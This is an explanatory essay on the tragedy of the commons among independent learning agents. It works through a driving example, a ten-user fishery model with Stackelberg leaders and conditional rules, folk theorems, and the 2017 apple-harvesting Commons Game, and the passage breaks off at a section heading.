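# The tragedy of the commons among independent learning agents, and whether one clever agent can prevent it

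## Shared resources, independent learners and the claim about a clever agent

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and each unit that one user takes leaves less for the others. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing land are the usual examples. A common-pool resource that renews itself has a stock and a flow. The stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, such as the fish now in a lake. The flow is the amount that the stock yields over a period, such as the fish that a year of breeding adds. Users can take the flow indefinitely, but its size depends on the stock. If they take more than the flow this year, the stock falls and next year's flow shrinks. If they do this for enough years, they run out of fish.

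The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a common-pool resource by users who each do what is best for themselves. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, took the idea from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd and retold it with herdsmen on an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so every herdsman adds animals. Hardin thought the only solutions were property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes. But the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues collected many cases in which fishers and irrigators wrote their own rules, monitored one another and punished offenders, and the resource lasted. Hardin's prediction held up fairly well where the users were strangers who could not talk to each other, and software that learns on its own is in much the same position.

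### A hundred people who can drive or walk

*Social Impact*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates the tragedy with a numerical example. A hundred people each choose between driving and walking. Driving gives the driver 10 units of utility but does 100 units of damage, shared equally, so everyone, including the driver, loses 1 unit for each car. Walking gives the walker 1 unit and harms nobody.

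If k of the other 99 people drive, a person ends up with 10 − 1 − k by driving and 1 − k by walking. Driving is better by 8, whatever k is. Game theorists call an action dominant if it is better whatever the others do. Driving is dominant for each person, so all hundred drive.

Now let one of them see the trap and walk.

| Who walks | Each walker gets | Each driver gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
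| Nobody | – | −90 | −9,000 |
| One person | −98 | −89 | −8,909 |
| Ten people | −89 | −80 | −8,090 |
| Everyone | 1 | – | 100 |

The lone walker loses 8 units, and the other 99 people gain 1 each. The group gains 91 units, out of the 9,100 between the worst row and the best, and every remaining driver has as much reason to drive as before. If ten people walked, they would each be slightly better off than when everyone drove (−89 against −90), but any one of them could still gain 8 by driving.

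Whether a selfish person drives depends on the size of the group. If the same 100 units of damage are spread over N people, the driver's own share is 100/N, so driving beats walking by 9 − 100/N. That number is positive for groups of twelve or more but negative for smaller groups, where a perfectly selfish person walks. The example also has no stock, so today's driving doesn't affect tomorrow's payoffs, whereas fish left in a lake today breed.

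### How independent learners learn, and where they end up

An independent learner is an agent that improves its own behaviour from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Unlike the hundred people, it does not have to calculate, and it does not even need the information that it is in a game. It acts, observes the reward, adjusts its behaviour, and repeats this many thousands of times. Its reward function is the rule that assigns its reward, and has the same role as a utility function in economics. Its update rule is the procedure by which it changes its behaviour after experience. Two agents can have the same reward function and different update rules.

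Q-learning is a common update rule. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries one at random. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly, by shifting its action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward.

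Both methods come from the study of a single agent in a world with fixed rules, where the same action in the same situation always has the same odds of leading to the same results. This no longer holds when other agents are learning too. Someone who walks on a day when 60 others drive gets −59. If all 99 others have since learned to drive, the same walk earns −98, although nothing in the walker's own situation has changed. Researchers call such a world non-stationary, and Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, describe this as the key challenge of learning among other agents. According to *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it removes the usual guarantees that a single learner will converge. It can also mislead the learner. An agent that compares the −59 it once got for walking with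 the −90 it now gets for driving would rate walking higher, although driving was better by 8 on both days.

Even so, there is good reason to expect such learners to end up driving. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, and the only one in the example is for everyone to drive. A no-regret learner's average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. This comparison takes the others' choices as given, so the best single action is always to drive, and each day of walking gave the learner exactly 8 less than driving would have. Its average shortfall can therefore approach zero only if the share of days on which it walks does too. A clever agent's best hope is to make the assumption of fixed choices false, so that what a learner does affects what the others do.

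Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, expect both gradient ascent and Q-learning with random exploration to converge to the worst shared outcome in a game where the conflict of interest looks almost negligible. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7. Each earns the lower of the two qualities, and the agent that picked the lower one gets a bonus of 4 (2 each if they tie). If both pick 7, both earn 9. An agent that drops to 6 earns 10, so one drops, the other undercuts it, and the only stable outcome is for both to pick 0 and earn 2. They did not run an experiment to test this prediction.

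In simulations, this is only a tendency. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the drivers' problem, each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) ran Q-learners with no memory of past play through a family of such games, with 1,000 runs for each setting of the payoffs. The agents learned mutual defection only at the low settings. At the high settings they cooperated in irregular cycles, because a spell of mutual defection quickly lowered their estimates of the value of defecting and both went back to cooperating.

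Memory weakens the prediction further. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives its players a memory of one round and notes that endless repetition can create equilibria other than mutual defection. The equilibrium a population reaches may depend on its members' learning rates. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners. Each had one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another for after the other player defected. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied, it settled on a generous form of tit for tat (return cooperation, forgive some defections) with close to the best possible payoffs for the group, because the slow learners were still reciprocating when it mattered.

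### What the 2017 paper claimed

The claim about a clever agent comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), in which groups of learning agents harvested apples. It appears in the introduction, in a summary of economic theory that precedes the experiments. According to this summary, users keep taking from a shared resource as long as each one's share of the damage is smaller than the gain from one more unit. Even an especially clever agent who noticed the trap "could not unilaterally alter the outcome by restraining their own behavior". The paper then restates this in game-theoretic terms: such problems have Nash equilibria that are bad for the group, and taking is typically dominant over restraint.

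Those other words do not quite mean the same thing. In an equilibrium, nobody *gains* by changing alone, but one agent may still be able to change what happens, as the lone walker did by 91 units. The walker could not give anybody else a reason to walk, and in that sense the claim is right. Hardin had already gone further. He argued that if a society appeals to conscience, those who respond lose ground to those who don't, and conscience slowly disappears.

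But the walker in this story walks whatever the others do. The sentence covers only this kind of unconditional restraint, where an agent takes less however the others act. It doesn't cover conditional strategies, in which an agent's actions depend on what the others have done. The standard example is the grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. Against a grim trigger, a defector gets 4 once and then 1 per round, while a cooperator gets 3 per round. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, even a selfish player does better by cooperating whenever γ is above one third.

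That is not enough to refute the 2017 claim. A grim trigger works very badly with a learner that explores, because the first random defection ends cooperation for good and the learner never gets to compare cooperating with defecting. It also addresses only one opponent. Fatima and colleagues observe that a player can shape a single partner's behaviour by rewarding and punishing it, but that the effect of one player's actions may be harder to discern among many players.

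### What counts as changing a utility function

The question of whether one clever agent can prevent the tragedy is usually worth asking only if the agent may not change anyone's utility function. This restriction could rule out between one and four different interventions, depending on how it is interpreted.

Editing an agent's reward function doesn't count under any reading of the claim, because an agent rewarded for its own catch becomes a different agent once its reward includes its neighbour's catch.

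It is harder to say whether changing an update rule counts as changing an agent's utility function. The mixed learning rates of Wolfe and Plotkin turned defection into cooperation without altering any payoff, so they seem to have left the utility functions intact. But Wolfe and Plotkin also mention earlier work in which agents computed their updates from a weighted mix of their own payoff and the group's average. Although this is formally a change to the update rule, the agent behaves just as it would with an edited reward function. In either case, a clever agent that is only one user among many would need access to the other agents' learning code to make the change.

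An agent could also pay others. If a person already values money, paying them to walk does not change their utility function. But if the payment reaches a learning agent as an extra number in its reward signal, I would not know how to distinguish it from an edit to the agent's utility function, and the agent could not distinguish them either.

 

A lone payer would lose out in any case, because getting one driver to walk takes a payment of more than 8, and one car fewer is worth only 1 to the payer. *Social Impact* proposes taxing each driver 99, the damage that a car does to the other people. This works but needs an authority to collect the tax. Researchers disagree on how to classify payment. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) separates reward shaping, which adds a term to an agent's reward, from opponent shaping, which influences what other agents learn. It counts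 sharing one's rewards as opponent shaping, along with adapting one's own actions.

An agent's actions can change what other agents earn from theirs without altering anyone's reward function. Wolfe and Plotkin give the clearest account of this. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, where b is larger than c. Let r be the other player's reciprocity, meaning how much more likely it is to cooperate after the first player cooperates than after the first player defects. Each extra unit of cooperation then reduces the first player's payoff by c and returns b × r. A selfish learner therefore cooperates more when r is above c/b and less when r is below it. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the threshold is one half.

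A player who always defects has r = 0, and so does a player who always cooperates. Both therefore give a selfish learner the same incentive to defect, which is the 2017 claim in algebraic form. Under the same payoffs, a reciprocator with r near 1 gives the learner an incentive to cooperate. Group size again limits this effect, because each of the 2,500 learners in the simulation follows its average payoff against everyone, and a single reciprocator contributes only one term to that average.

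### Redesigning the rewards instead

A designer who controls all the agents can act more directly by writing their rewards so that selfish learning does no harm. In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer rewarded each agent with the total for the whole system minus what that total would be if the agent's own contribution were replaced by a fixed one. If the fixed contribution for each of the hundred people is "absent", driving gives a reward of 10 − 100 = −90 and walking gives 1, so everyone walks. Rewarding each agent with the plain total would also align them, but in a large system an agent can hardly detect its own effect on the total. Another way to change the rewards is inequity aversion, which penalizes an agent for getting much more or much less than others. In *D3C* (2022), Gemp, McKee and colleagues let the agents change their own objectives. Each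 agent starts with only its own losses and learns how far to mix them with those of the others, so as to narrow the gap between what selfish agents reach and the best the group could do.

One agent can't do any of this when a hundred agents belong to a hundred different owners, because no one has the right to rewrite all the rewards. The owners could agree to rewrite them, and Gemp and colleagues found in several test domains that agents which opted in were better off. But if one owner's agent keeps its old reward while the other 99 agents walk, that owner collects 9 instead of 1.

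## A fishery with ten users, worked through

If nobody can rewrite everyone's rewards, a clever agent can use only its own actions. A small model of a fishery shows what those actions can achieve. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real fishery.

Ten users each choose an effort x_i, such as the number of boats they send out. X is the sum of the ten efforts, and user i earns

$$x_i\,(1 - X)$$

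The fishery is empty and everyone earns nothing when X reaches 1 or more. The factor 1 − X is both the catch per unit of effort and the long-run size of the fish stock. Suppose an unfished stock has size 1, and a stock of size n grows by n(1 − n) a year while the boats take Xn. Growth and catch balance when n = 1 − X. So the model describes a fishery whose stock has already settled at this size, and leaves out the years it takes to get there.

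### Where ten selfish learners end up

If user i raises its effort slightly, it earns 1 − X per unit of extra effort, but it also reduces the catch per unit of its existing effort. The slope of its payoff is therefore 1 − X − x_i. In a Nash equilibrium this slope is zero for every user, so each x_i equals 1 − X. Adding up the ten efforts gives X = 10(1 − X), so X = 10/11. Each user's effort is 1/11 and each earns 1/121, or about 0.0083. The stock is about 9% of its natural size.

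The ten users together earn X(1 − X), which is highest at X = 1/2. This is the social optimum, the joint behaviour with the highest total reward. If they split the effort evenly, each user makes an effort of 0.05 and earns 0.025, three times as much as in the equilibrium, with about half the boats.

*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter on strategic games, solves the same model for any number of users n. Each user makes an effort of 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)², so the group's total earnings shrink towards zero as n grows. The chapter also finds equilibria in which everyone earns zero, because the others are already overfishing so badly that no change by one user makes a difference. It notes that the algebra is nearly the same as in Cournot competition, where companies choose their output at the same time and the price falls as total output rises. The "overuse" in that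 case benefits customers, who pay less, but the fishery model has no customers.

Gradient learners find the equilibrium without solving anything. Let each user repeatedly change its effort by a small step size η times the slope of its own payoff:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \eta\,(1 - X - x_i)$$

Adding the ten updates gives X ← X + η(10 − 11X), so each step multiplies the distance between X and 10/11 by 1 − 11η. Each step also multiplies the difference between any two users' efforts by 1 − η. Both shrink to zero as long as η is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Even if the users start at the social optimum, all ten start adding boats, because the slope there is 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 for each of them.

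### One user holds back

Now suppose that one user, the leader, sees all this and fixes its effort at L, while the other nine keep learning. Let S be the total effort of the nine. Each of them settles where its effort equals 1 − L − S, which gives

$$S = 0.9\,(1 - L), \qquad X = 0.9 + 0.1\,L$$

For every boat the leader withdraws, the other nine users together add 0.9 of a boat. If the leader takes nothing, X falls only from 0.909 to 0.9. Each of the nine then earns 0.01 instead of 0.0083, while the leader gives up all its income. Reaching X = 1/2 by abstention alone would require nine of the ten users to abstain.

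One user's restraint achieves less here than in the drivers' problem, where the lone walker took a whole car off the road. In the fishery, restraint by one user makes fishing more attractive to the others, who offset most of it by fishing more. The size of this offset depends on how the others' incentives respond, and in some traffic cases other drivers do not fill the space the walker leaves.

The ten-user model may exaggerate the effect because it has no stock that carries over from year to year. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) studied two countries fishing a stock that does. In the standard version, each country values a catch by the logarithm of its size, and any amount y left in the sea grows to yᵃ by the next season, with a between 0 and 1. Let m be a times each country's yearly discount factor. A sole owner would leave a share m of the stock each season, while n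 countries each acting in their own interest would leave a share m/(m + n(1 − m)).

When m = 0.8, one owner leaves 80% of the fish, two countries leave 67%, and ten leave 29%. If one of the ten stops fishing, the share left rises only to 31%. The other nine catch about 69% of what the abstainer gave up, which is less than 90% but still most of it.

### One user moves first

A leader that cares only about its own catch can use the same equations differently. It knows that the nine will settle at S = 0.9(1 − L), so it expects to earn

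$$L\,(1 - X) = 0.1\,L\,(1 - L)$$

This is highest at L = 0.5. The leader takes half the fishery, the other nine cut back to 0.45 between them, and X rises to 0.95. The leader earns 0.025, three times its Nash payoff, while the others drop to 0.0025 each. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to an action first, knowing that the followers will respond as best they can. So a leader that is clever in this way makes the tragedy worse.

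The leader doesn't need to know the formula. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ratto, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who each vary their action slightly, measure their own cost and drift in whichever direction lowers it. When the two adapt at similar speeds, they end up close to the Nash equilibrium. When one follows the same update rule much more slowly, the other has always finished responding by the time the slow one moves. The slow player's cost measurements therefore reflect that response, and by lowering this cost it ends up as the Stackelberg leader.

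Ratto and colleagues tried this on a version of the fish war with a stock of 1.259. When the players adapted at similar speeds, their catches settled near 0.3 and 0.9. When the second player adapted fifty times as fast as the first, the first took about 1.19 and the second about 0.02. The combined catch rose only slightly, but nearly all of it went to the slower player. This game breaks several assumptions of their convergence proof, so the evidence here comes from the simulation.

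A leader with a large enough stake has more reason to conserve, but the stake has to be very large. *Fishing as a Supergame* (Hannesson, 1997) models a country that controls most of a fish stock, while the rest strays into the open sea, where anyone can fish it down until fishing is no longer profitable. The country takes this into account when choosing the best stock to leave in its own waters. In the main example, where an untouched stock is 1, a country that controls the whole stock leaves 0.347. A country that controls 95% leaves only 0.260, because others catch too much of the fish it leaves, and the fishery's total value is a third lower. At 90% control, the total value is almost 60% lower than under full control.

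The result also changes if the leader is a coalition. Long (2011), in *A Stackelberg Analysis of the Potential for Cooperation in Straddling Stock Fisheries*, let a group of cooperating countries move first against the countries outside it, and found that both the stock and the total profit rise as the group grows. The same is true in the ten-user model. If k users act as one leader, X is 1 − 1/(2(11 − k)). With six members that is 0.9, slightly below the Nash level, and with all ten it is the social optimum. But the six members each earn 1/120, barely more than the 1/121 they would earn without the coalition, while each of the four outsiders earns 0.01.

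### One user follows a rule

So far the leader has chosen an amount of effort. It can instead choose a rule that makes its effort depend on S, the effort of the other nine. This conditional strategy changes what an extra boat brings in.

Suppose the leader takes nothing as long as S is at most 0.5, and adds k units of its own effort for each unit above that. At S = 0.5 each of the nine makes an effort of 1/18 and earns 0.5 per unit. If one of them adds a sliver of effort, it gains 0.5 per unit added. But total effort rises by 1 + k per unit added, and this lowers the yield on the 1/18 it was already making. The addition doesn't pay if

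$$\frac{1 + k}{18} \ge \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is, } k \ge 8$$

None of the nine gains by cutting effort either, because the leader's effort is already zero and can't fall further in response. So S = 0.5 is an equilibrium for the nine. The fishery is at the social optimum, each of the nine earns 0.028, and the leader earns nothing.

A leader that wants some fish for itself can aim for a lower S and take the rest of the 0.5. The slope that holds the nine at S is then 4.5/S − 1. For S = 0.25 this is 17, which gives the rule

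$$x_L = 17S - 4$$

Suppose the leader takes 17S − 4, where S is the total the other nine take, and takes nothing when this is negative. While the leader's take is positive, each of the nine earns x_i(5 − 18S). The slope of this in x_i is 5 − 18S − 18x_i, which is zero for all nine when S = 0.25. The leader then also takes 0.25, so X = 0.5. The leader earns 0.125 and the others earn about 0.014 each. Everyone earns more than in the Nash equilibrium, but the leader earns about fifteen times as much and the others about two thirds more.

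The leader could take even more. The other nine remain better off than in the Nash equilibrium until the leader's effort reaches about 0.35, which earns it about 0.176. The leader could also split the gains equally by using the rule x_L = 9S − 4, under which all ten users make an effort of 0.05 and earn 0.025. The model gives no reason to prefer any of these rules, so whoever writes the rule decides how to divide the gains.

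| What the leader does | Leader's effort | Effort of the nine | X | Leader earns | Each other user earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns like the rest | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Takes nothing | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Commits to half | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Takes nothing up to S = 0.5, then punishes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Follows 17S − 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
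| Follows 9S − 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Follows 17S − 4, but the nine treat its effort as fixed | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |

### What can go wrong with the rule

The last row of the table shows the most important failure. The rule works only if the nine notice that the leader reacts to them. Suppose instead that each takes the leader's current effort as given and climbs the slope 1 − X − x_i, as before. The nine then settle where S/9 = 5 − 18S, which gives S = 45/163, or about 0.28. The rule sets the leader's effort at 0.69, so X is 0.97. The nine earn about a ninth of their Nash payoff and never learn that fishing less would have made the leader fish less too. The leader still earns 0.021, more than in the Nash equilibrium, so judged by its own payoff this is not necessarily a failure.

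Whether real learners would make this mistake depends partly on timing. A learner that adds a boat and then checks its catch will see the effect of the leader's reaction if the leader reacts before the learner checks. If the leader adjusts only once a month and the learner experiments daily, nearly every experiment will make extra boats look profitable. Fish stocks also take time to respond, which makes the problem worse. A player using a zero-determinant strategy, which forces a linear relation between the players' long-run payoffs in a repeated game, reacts from one round to the next.

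Even learners whose updates reflect the leader's reaction may fail to settle. With ten ordinary learners, the step size η had to be below 2/11. Under the rule 17S − 4, each step multiplies the distance between S and its equilibrium by 1 − 180η, so η has to be below 1/90, about 0.011. If nine learners use η = 0.05, which would have been safe in the ordinary fishery, and S starts 0.001 too high, one step leaves it 0.008 too low, and it keeps swinging between too high and too low. The fair rule is gentler and allows step sizes up to 0.02, but the leader has no control over the step sizes the others use.

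All of this gets harder as the group grows. With N users, a leader that wants to hold the rest at S = 0.25 needs a slope of 2N − 3, and the largest stable step is 1/(N(N − 1)). For a hundred users, that means 197 units of extra effort for every unit the others add, and a largest stable step of about 0.0001. The leader doesn't have to know who added a boat, but it does have to measure S very accurately. With ten users, an error of 0.01 in its reading of S changes its own effort by 0.17.

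The leader also needs enough boats to carry out the rule. If the nine start at the Nash equilibrium, S is 0.82, and the rule 17S − 4 gives the leader an effort of almost 10, which is impossible in a fishery that is empty at 1. The leader first has to expand gradually, which reduces the others' effort to S = 0.9(1 − L). The rule becomes feasible once L reaches about 0.69, more than seven times the leader's effort at the Nash equilibrium. Under the fair rule it needs about 0.45, five times its Nash effort. An ordinary user that happens to be clever wouldn't have this capacity, and most of it would sit idle once the others had learned restraint.

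Finally, the leader needs a reason to follow the rule. It has one when the punishment is small, because it catches fish while punishing and earns more than if it hadn't reacted. But if one user doubles its effort from 0.028 to 0.056, the rule requires the leader to raise its own effort to 0.72, which brings X to exactly 1 and everyone's income to zero. The leader would earn 0.13 by choosing half that effort, 0.36, and if the others expect it to do so, the threat no longer deters them. Even when nobody misbehaves, the leader could earn more by breaking the rule, since its best response to S = 0.25 is 0.375 and the rule limits it to 0.25. A leader that is itself a selfish learner would therefore gradually unlearn the rule.

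### Threats that everybody makes

Repetition gives players another reason to carry out threats, because they lose future cooperation if they don't. Suppose all ten users follow a grim trigger: they keep to the fair optimum until someone cheats, then play the Nash equilibrium in every later round. If the other nine stay at 0.05 each, a user's best cheat is to go to 0.275, which earns it 0.0756 for one round instead of 0.025. After that it gets 0.0083 per round. A user gains nothing by cheating if each round counts at least 0.75 times as much as the one before. With a hundred users, that threshold rises to 0.96.

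This is one case of the folk theorems, which textbooks such as *Game Theory, Alive* prove in several versions. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any achievable set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the fishery, the others can hold any player to zero by overfishing. So practically every division of the 0.25 is an equilibrium of the repeated game, including the fair one and the one in which the leader gets half. The original tragedy is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't establish whether learners will find it.

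It also requires more than one clever agent, because in a typical folk-theorem equilibrium everybody knows the plan and helps to punish anyone who breaks it. A single user with enough boats could do all the punishing in this fishery, but the others would still have to work out why they were being punished.

How many users can such threats hold together when there is a real stock? In Hannesson's model the others discover a cheat after one season and then fish the stock down until fishing no longer pays. Cooperation survives if

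$$N < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\pi^0 - \pi^*}{\pi^d}$$

Here δ is the weight of next year relative to this year, π⁰ is the fishery's yearly profit under cooperation, π* is its profit during the punishment, and πᵈ is what a cheat gains in the one season before the others react. The cheat keeps all of πᵈ but bears only 1/N of the later losses, so cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group. For a slow-growing stock that is cheap to fish, the largest group that can sustain cooperation is two users at a discount rate of about 11%, three at 5% and fifteen at 1%. If one user has lower costs than the rest, this limit quickly falls to little more than two.

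In Hannesson's model, cooperation is much easier to sustain when the fish move slowly between the users' areas, because a cheat can then empty only its own waters before the others notice. At the same 11% discount rate, cooperation can survive with any number of users, but at 18% the limit falls back to seven.

Threats of this kind require memory. In Levhari and Mirman's fish war, each country reacts only to the current stock, so a country that finds few fish responds the same way whether a neighbour overfished or the stock fell by chance. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the countries' strategies also depend on the history of play and worked out when the resulting equilibria are efficient, meaning that no country could do better without another doing worse. He also asked which equilibria would survive if the countries could renegotiate, since after one cheats,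 all of them may prefer to skip the punishment.

Because the stock changes with how much the users catch, the fishery is a stochastic game, meaning a game whose state changes with the players' actions. Folk theorems exist for these games too, but they usually assume that the available long-run payoffs don't depend on where the game starts, so that no mistake is permanent. That assumption fails if the users can fish the stock to extinction while they are learning to cooperate, because cooperating afterwards can't bring it back.

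### Several leaders and one responsible population

A user in these models can also stand for a whole country or company. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several populations that share one resource. In one "responsible" population, people switch between low and high consumption depending on which has the higher payoff, and a policy such as a subsidy makes low consumption more attractive as the resource runs down. In the other M populations, which are "greedy", everybody consumes heavily. Each greedy population has a leader that sets its extraction rate, and the leader's payoff is that rate times the level at which the resource settles.

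The game between the greedy leaders has exactly one equilibrium in which they all extract at the same rate without destroying the resource. If the resource level falls linearly as they extract more, each of the M leaders takes 1/(M + 1) of the most the resource can bear. This is the formula from the ten-user fishery, with leaders in place of users.

The effect of increasing M depends on the responsible population's policy. Suppose the resource is nearly gone and a member of that population interacts with a low consumer. If the policy still gives low consumption a higher payoff than high consumption, the resource survives any number of greedy populations. With one set of numbers from the paper's simulations, it settles at about 28% of its full level when the difference in payoff is 0.8 and about 9% when it is 0.2. If the payoff for low consumption is instead lower by 1, the resource dwindles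 to nothing as greedy populations are added.

Here, one party's conditional restraint does save the resource, but the responsible population takes less when the others take more, which is the opposite of the leader's rule in the fishery. It can do this because it is large and because its members' low consumption actively restores the resource, more than a fishery user can by staying in port. In the cases where the resource survives with many greedy populations, every member of the responsible population ends up consuming little, and the greedy leaders extract exactly as much as those members restore.

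The greedy leaders stop at this total only because the resource would collapse if they extracted any more. At exactly this total, a range of resource levels is stable, and Vahmian and Paarporn assume the highest. They also assume that the leaders can see each other's extraction and calculate their best responses. Learners that had to find this limit by trial and error could easily exceed it. Even when the resource survives, each greedy population's payoff shrinks towards zero as the number of greedy populations grows, because they are dividing a fixed amount.

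## Twelve agents harvesting apples

Each user in the fishery model adjusts a single number and can measure how its income responds. Perolat and colleagues gave their agents a harder task. In their Commons Game, twelve agents walk around a grid and collect apples. They must learn by trial and error where the apples are, how fast to pick them and how to deal with the other agents. An agent's only reward is 1 for each apple it collects.

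Apples grow back at fixed spots, and they grow faster where more apples remain nearby. On each step, the chance that an empty spot gets a new apple depends on the number of apples within two squares of it:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of a new apple per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
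| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Suppose one apple is left in a patch with ten empty spots around it. As long as that apple stays there, the patch grows a new one about every ten steps at first, and faster once there are several. If an agent eats the last apple, no more will grow there. An agent that had the patch to itself would benefit from leaving that apple alone. But if rivals are nearby, it gains nothing by leaving an apple that one of them will eat a moment later.

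A dead patch stays dead only until the episode ends after 1,000 steps, when the map resets with all its apples. Unlike real fishers, the agents can therefore deplete the stock hundreds of times and still have a full one to learn on.

Agents can also fire a "time-out beam", five squares wide, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward, but the target can't collect apples while it is away, and the shooter spends time aiming that it could have spent picking. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), however, uses a version of the game in which a hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward and each shot subtracts 1 from the shooter's.

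### What the agents see and how they learn

The agents use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates Q(s, a) with a neural network because an agent sees too many different scenes to keep a separate estimate for each. Every agent has its own network and learns only from its own observations and rewards. It acts at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions then falls steadily to one in ten. The discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away counts for 37% of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away for less than 1%.

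Two details of this setup limit even a very clever agent. An agent sees itself in blue and all the others in red, so it can't recognise the one that ate the last apple in a patch. Its action also depends only on what it sees at that moment, an area reaching 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. Without memory, it can't play grim trigger or tit for tat. Like the countries in the fish war, it can react only to the current stock.

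### Four measures of how the group is doing

A single learner's progress shows up in its reward. In a group, every agent can get better at collecting apples while all of them collect fewer, so Perolat and colleagues track four measures. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode and Rⁱ the number of apples that agent i collects in the episode. The first two measures are efficiency and equality:

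$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same number of apples, and 1/12 if one of the twelve agents collects everything.

The other two are sustainability and peace:

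$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

Here tⁱ is the average time at which agent i collects its apples, and I is 1 on each step that an agent spends in time-out and 0 otherwise. Sustainability is about 500 if the agents pick steadily through all 1,000 steps, and about 250 if they pick steadily but run out halfway. Sustainability measures only timing, so a group that collected a single apple at step 900 would score 900. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out, so with twelve agents it is at most 12. Each hit lowers it by 0.025.

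### Plenty, depletion and recovery

On a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple, one deep Q-learner playing alone found a nearly optimal route and kept the apples growing. The twelve agents play on a larger map, which one agent can't strip of apples by itself but several together easily can.

Their training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted until about episode 900, the agents wandered about and ate whatever they bumped into. The stock stayed healthy, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also stopped firing the beam after learning that it brought them nothing.

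Apples may be plentiful early on partly because agents hit each other with the beam by accident. Firing is one of eight possible actions, so an agent that acts at random fires about 125 times per episode, and some of those shots must hit someone. As the agents learn to stop firing, more of them are on the map at any one time, and each is better at finding apples.

The second phase begins around episode 900. The agents now harvest as fast as they can, and the apples have no time to grow back. Sustainability drops sharply, and efficiency falls with it. At the low point, the agents collect fewer than half as many apples per episode as they did when they acted at random. In a recorded episode from this phase, the last apple is gone by about step 500.

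From about episode 1,500 the stock recovers. When apples are scarce, the agents learn that removing a rival lets them eat the apples it would have taken. They then start removing rivals when apples are less scarce too. Peace falls steadily while efficiency and sustainability climb. After thousands of episodes, efficiency and sustainability are slightly higher than at the start, when the agents moved at random.

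The apples come back because some agents are always in time-out, so fewer are picking and more apples survive to seed new ones. No agent has learned to hold back for the good of the others. The remaining agents probably can't make up for the absent agents as easily as the fishery's users could, because each has to walk to an apple before picking it and can pick at most one per step.

The agents show no sign of using the beam as a punishment, though it looks like one. A punishment has to depend on what the target did, but these agents tag rivals that are in their way and can't keep track of which ones have been greedy. Being hit therefore teaches an agent little about picking more slowly.

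Perolat and colleagues also trained a group without the tagging action. Its sustainability was much lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. This narrows the paper's conclusion that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a commons. In this game, learning worked much better for that purpose when the agents could remove each other.

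### One agent with a beam

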